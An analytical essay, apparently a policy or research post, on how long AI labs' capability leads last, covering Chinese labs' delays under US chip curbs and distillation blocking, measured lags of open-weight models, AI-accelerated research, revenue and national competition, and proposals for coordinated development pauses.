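The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the early effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing.

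Moonshot's delay is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, while Z.AI's has other causes that the sources didn't specify. Z.AI partly worked around its problem by releasing GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If that holds up in use, better engineering can make up for some of the missing compute.

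The News International also reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, without saying how it obtained the estimate. The researchers reportedly put the company's lag at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. By that estimate, losing distillation could add three to six months to the lag.

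## How long AI leads last and what a lead is worth

A follower's lag is the time between a leading model reaching a score and the follower's model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured lags on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Each open-weight model's lag ran from the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

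Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December the open-weight lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it looks shortest just after a release.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. It scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi, but its lag was nearly twice as long. The best closed score rises in jumps, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in lag.

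### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements from 2026 put the lag at up to eight months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the research group Epoch AI averaged the lag of the best open-weight models on its own general index. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. One is from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch.

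| Source | Date | Follower | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
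| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

How large a lead appears depends most on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On three maths competitions, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a partly private set of abstract puzzles.

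Public tests can overstate a follower's ability because developers can tune their models for them, or the questions can end up in the training data. Tests on which every good model gets almost everything right also hide the leader's advantage. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so I trust its estimate of an eight-month gap more than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

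CAISI also estimated the size of the gap. It assumed that a model's odds of solving a task depend on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and that the odds triple with every 200 extra points of capability. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

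In cybersecurity, the lag depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on longer attacks against simulated networks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores behind Epoch's estimate come from only a few tests.

There is no agreed trend either. AISI's range was lower than the six to ten months found in its earlier tests, whereas Epoch's general average rose from three months in October 2025 to four. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the largest change. It divides language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. With each new era, the time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved.

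Three eras give only two comparisons, and each lag is measured against the model that opened the era. By the time a follower matches that model, the leader has usually released something better. Raschka instead measures lags against the best closed model at each date, and these don't fall steadily. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo at its release.

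All these comparisons use released models. Leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case their real lead is longer. Followers can hold models back too, but a developer that needs attention and customers has less reason to.

### Does the leader pull away?

A developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader can still fall further behind in compute efficiency if progress speeds up. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer whose methods are three months old needs about 1.6 times (6^0.25) as much compute as the leader for the same result. If progress becomes twice as fast, efficiency rises 36-fold a year, and the developer needs 2.4 times as much.

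Conversely, a follower's lag can shrink even if it gets no closer in efficiency. If both sides double their speed and the follower stays 1.6-fold behind, its lag falls from three months to six weeks. Something like this may explain the halving that Cloutier and colleagues found. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Followers that sped up as much would cover the same distance in about half the time.

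Raschka's scores may show a widening gap. On 3 December Kimi was about three months ahead of Ergo and three months behind the frontier, but it led Ergo by 14 points and trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 31. This is weak evidence, because points may be harder to gain at some levels of the index than at others.

The main argument that a leader could pull further ahead is that AI will automate AI research. A lab can use its strongest model to write code and run experiments before anyone else has the model, and so build the next one sooner. Suppose this doubles the leader's pace while a follower three months behind keeps to the old one. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, which puts the follower where the leader was seven and a half months earlier.

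The best evidence for such a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

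But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times if it includes other labs' models. At 1.4 times, the lag in the example would reach only about five and a half months after a year.

Google DeepMind's statements differ on how much AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. However, in an interview The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI that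 helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance might be keeping progress steady. I still put more weight on the October statement because it rests on a measured trend.

Followers can also use AI models as research assistants. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable as the best public model of early September, and any lab can run it. A leader's advantage therefore comes only from how much better its best model is than the followers' best, and from having the chips to run more copies and test more ideas.

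Those chips may matter even if training runs stay modest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations, less than outsiders typically assume. This seems to help followers, who can learn an algorithm more easily than they can buy a data centre. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the lab with the most chips may keep finding the new algorithms first.

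Much then depends on whether those algorithms stay secret. Anthropic evidently thinks some can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cloutier and colleagues expect rivals to work out every important advance eventually. Even if they are right, a leader that finds the next advance before rivals learn the last one will stay ahead. Automated research could help by finding advances faster and reducing the number of employees who know about them.

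### Commercial leads

A lab can be only three months ahead in capability and still earn far more than its followers. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

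In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens (the units of text that models read and write), although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. Customers kept choosing closed models even when a cheaper open one scored better. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to the open model in those cases would have saved customers across the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025.

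Customers may have been paying for reliability or for skills the benchmarks missed, so that spending was not necessarily all waste. But matching a leader's benchmark score did not win a follower the leader's customers.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models had taken the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price, and an investor predicted that open models would eventually take 95% of business queries.

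That would not necessarily ruin the frontier labs. If open models handled 95 of every 100 equal-sized queries at a price of 1 each, and closed models handled the other five at a price of 50 each, closed models would still account for 250 of the 345 spent, or 72%. At Nagle and Yue's price ratio of six to one, their share would be only 24%. The labs' revenue therefore depends on whether customers with the hardest problems will keep paying a very large premium.

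OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its users can easily switch models, and its counts leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. A strong open model also doesn't automatically attract users. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, but CAISI found that its first-month downloads were only a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's.

I think cheap open models threaten the frontier labs' growth more than their existing revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in the two months to the end of November, which fits that view, but OpenAI may instead have lost sales to Anthropic or Google.

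### National leads

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes the American lead over China as shrinking from perhaps three years in 2022 to months, and then seemingly to weeks in July 2026, when new models from Moonshot and Alibaba appeared. The article calls China's approach "fast following". "Weeks" looks too short, because Raschka puts Kimi K3, Moonshot's model that month, 95 days behind when its weights came out.

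Companies can change places without changing which country leads. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 on Epoch's index, with Google at 166. By 11 November, Anthropic led with 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. All three companies are American. Among open-weight models, China leads the United States, with Kimi about three months ahead of Ergo.

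China is also harder to force out of the AI race than any one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points to dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained one entirely on Chinese chips.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain economically from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, by spreading them through many industries over decades rather than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mechanised production more widely and trained many ordinary engineers to use them. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States,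 which adopted computers more widely.

On this view, a gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models matters much less than how well firms use them. Gul thinks China is more concerned than the United States with applying AI throughout its economy. But Ding has argued that China has been worse at spreading technologies than its research record suggests. The model's nationality may not matter much either, since an American company that cuts its costs with a Chinese open-weight model is spreading AI through the American economy.

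One reply is that AI differs from electricity if it can speed up its own improvement, since a generator didn't help its owner invent a better one within months. A country with a large enough lead in automated research might gain a decisive advantage before slower adoption elsewhere mattered much. Some uses also need very little adoption, since a single intelligence agency with a better hacking model can use it immediately.

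Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because none of those technologies could do research to improve itself. But the measured speed-ups are still modest and uncertain, so his argument about economic strength looks sound for now. By that argument, the United States also has an advantage that model lags don't measure, because serving AI to a whole economy takes many chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

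### What a short lead means for caution

A lead gives a developer time to test a dangerous model, or to help others prepare for it, before a less careful rival has the same capability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight cyber capabilities also leaves defenders less time to prepare. Once an open-weight model has a capability, nobody controls access to it, and users can easily get around the model's safeguards.

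In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

The lag of Chinese models would matter little to a lab that waited alone, because its closest rivals are other American labs, which were within three points of one another on Epoch's index in October. A lab that went 90 days without its best AI research assistant could easily lose its place, so it has a strong reason not to wait unless the others do.

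A rule binding all American labs would remove that problem, since none of them would lose ground to another. But the wait would use up some of their lead over foreign developers, and the share would depend on how long that lead is. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up nearly all of the lead over Kimi, which lagged by 64 to 93 days. It would use about a quarter to three-eighths of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured, and about a third to a half of the six- to seven-month lead in cybersecurity, where a rival that caught up could do harm soonest.

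These comparisons overstate how far a single wait would set the labs back, because the labs could keep working with older models and their own researchers. If AI assistance doubles a lab's pace and the lab gave up all of it for 90 days, it would do 45 days' worth of work and fall 45 days behind schedule. The delay would be shorter if it kept using the older models. Followers would also have less to copy if the labs held back the stronger model's outputs during the wait. Any private lead would add to the margin.

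Repeated waits put a lead at greater risk. If each one really caused a 90-day delay and foreign developers kept their pace, the third would use up even an eight-month lead. Limits on chips and model access might lengthen the lead in the meantime, but the reported effects of the 2026 limits are too recent to rely on.

Waiting a fixed number of days also provides less protection as progress speeds up, because each new model will be a bigger step from the last. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Labs would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. These limits would tie the wait to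 the risk, but the wait would have no end date and could outlast any of these leads if safety research went slowly.
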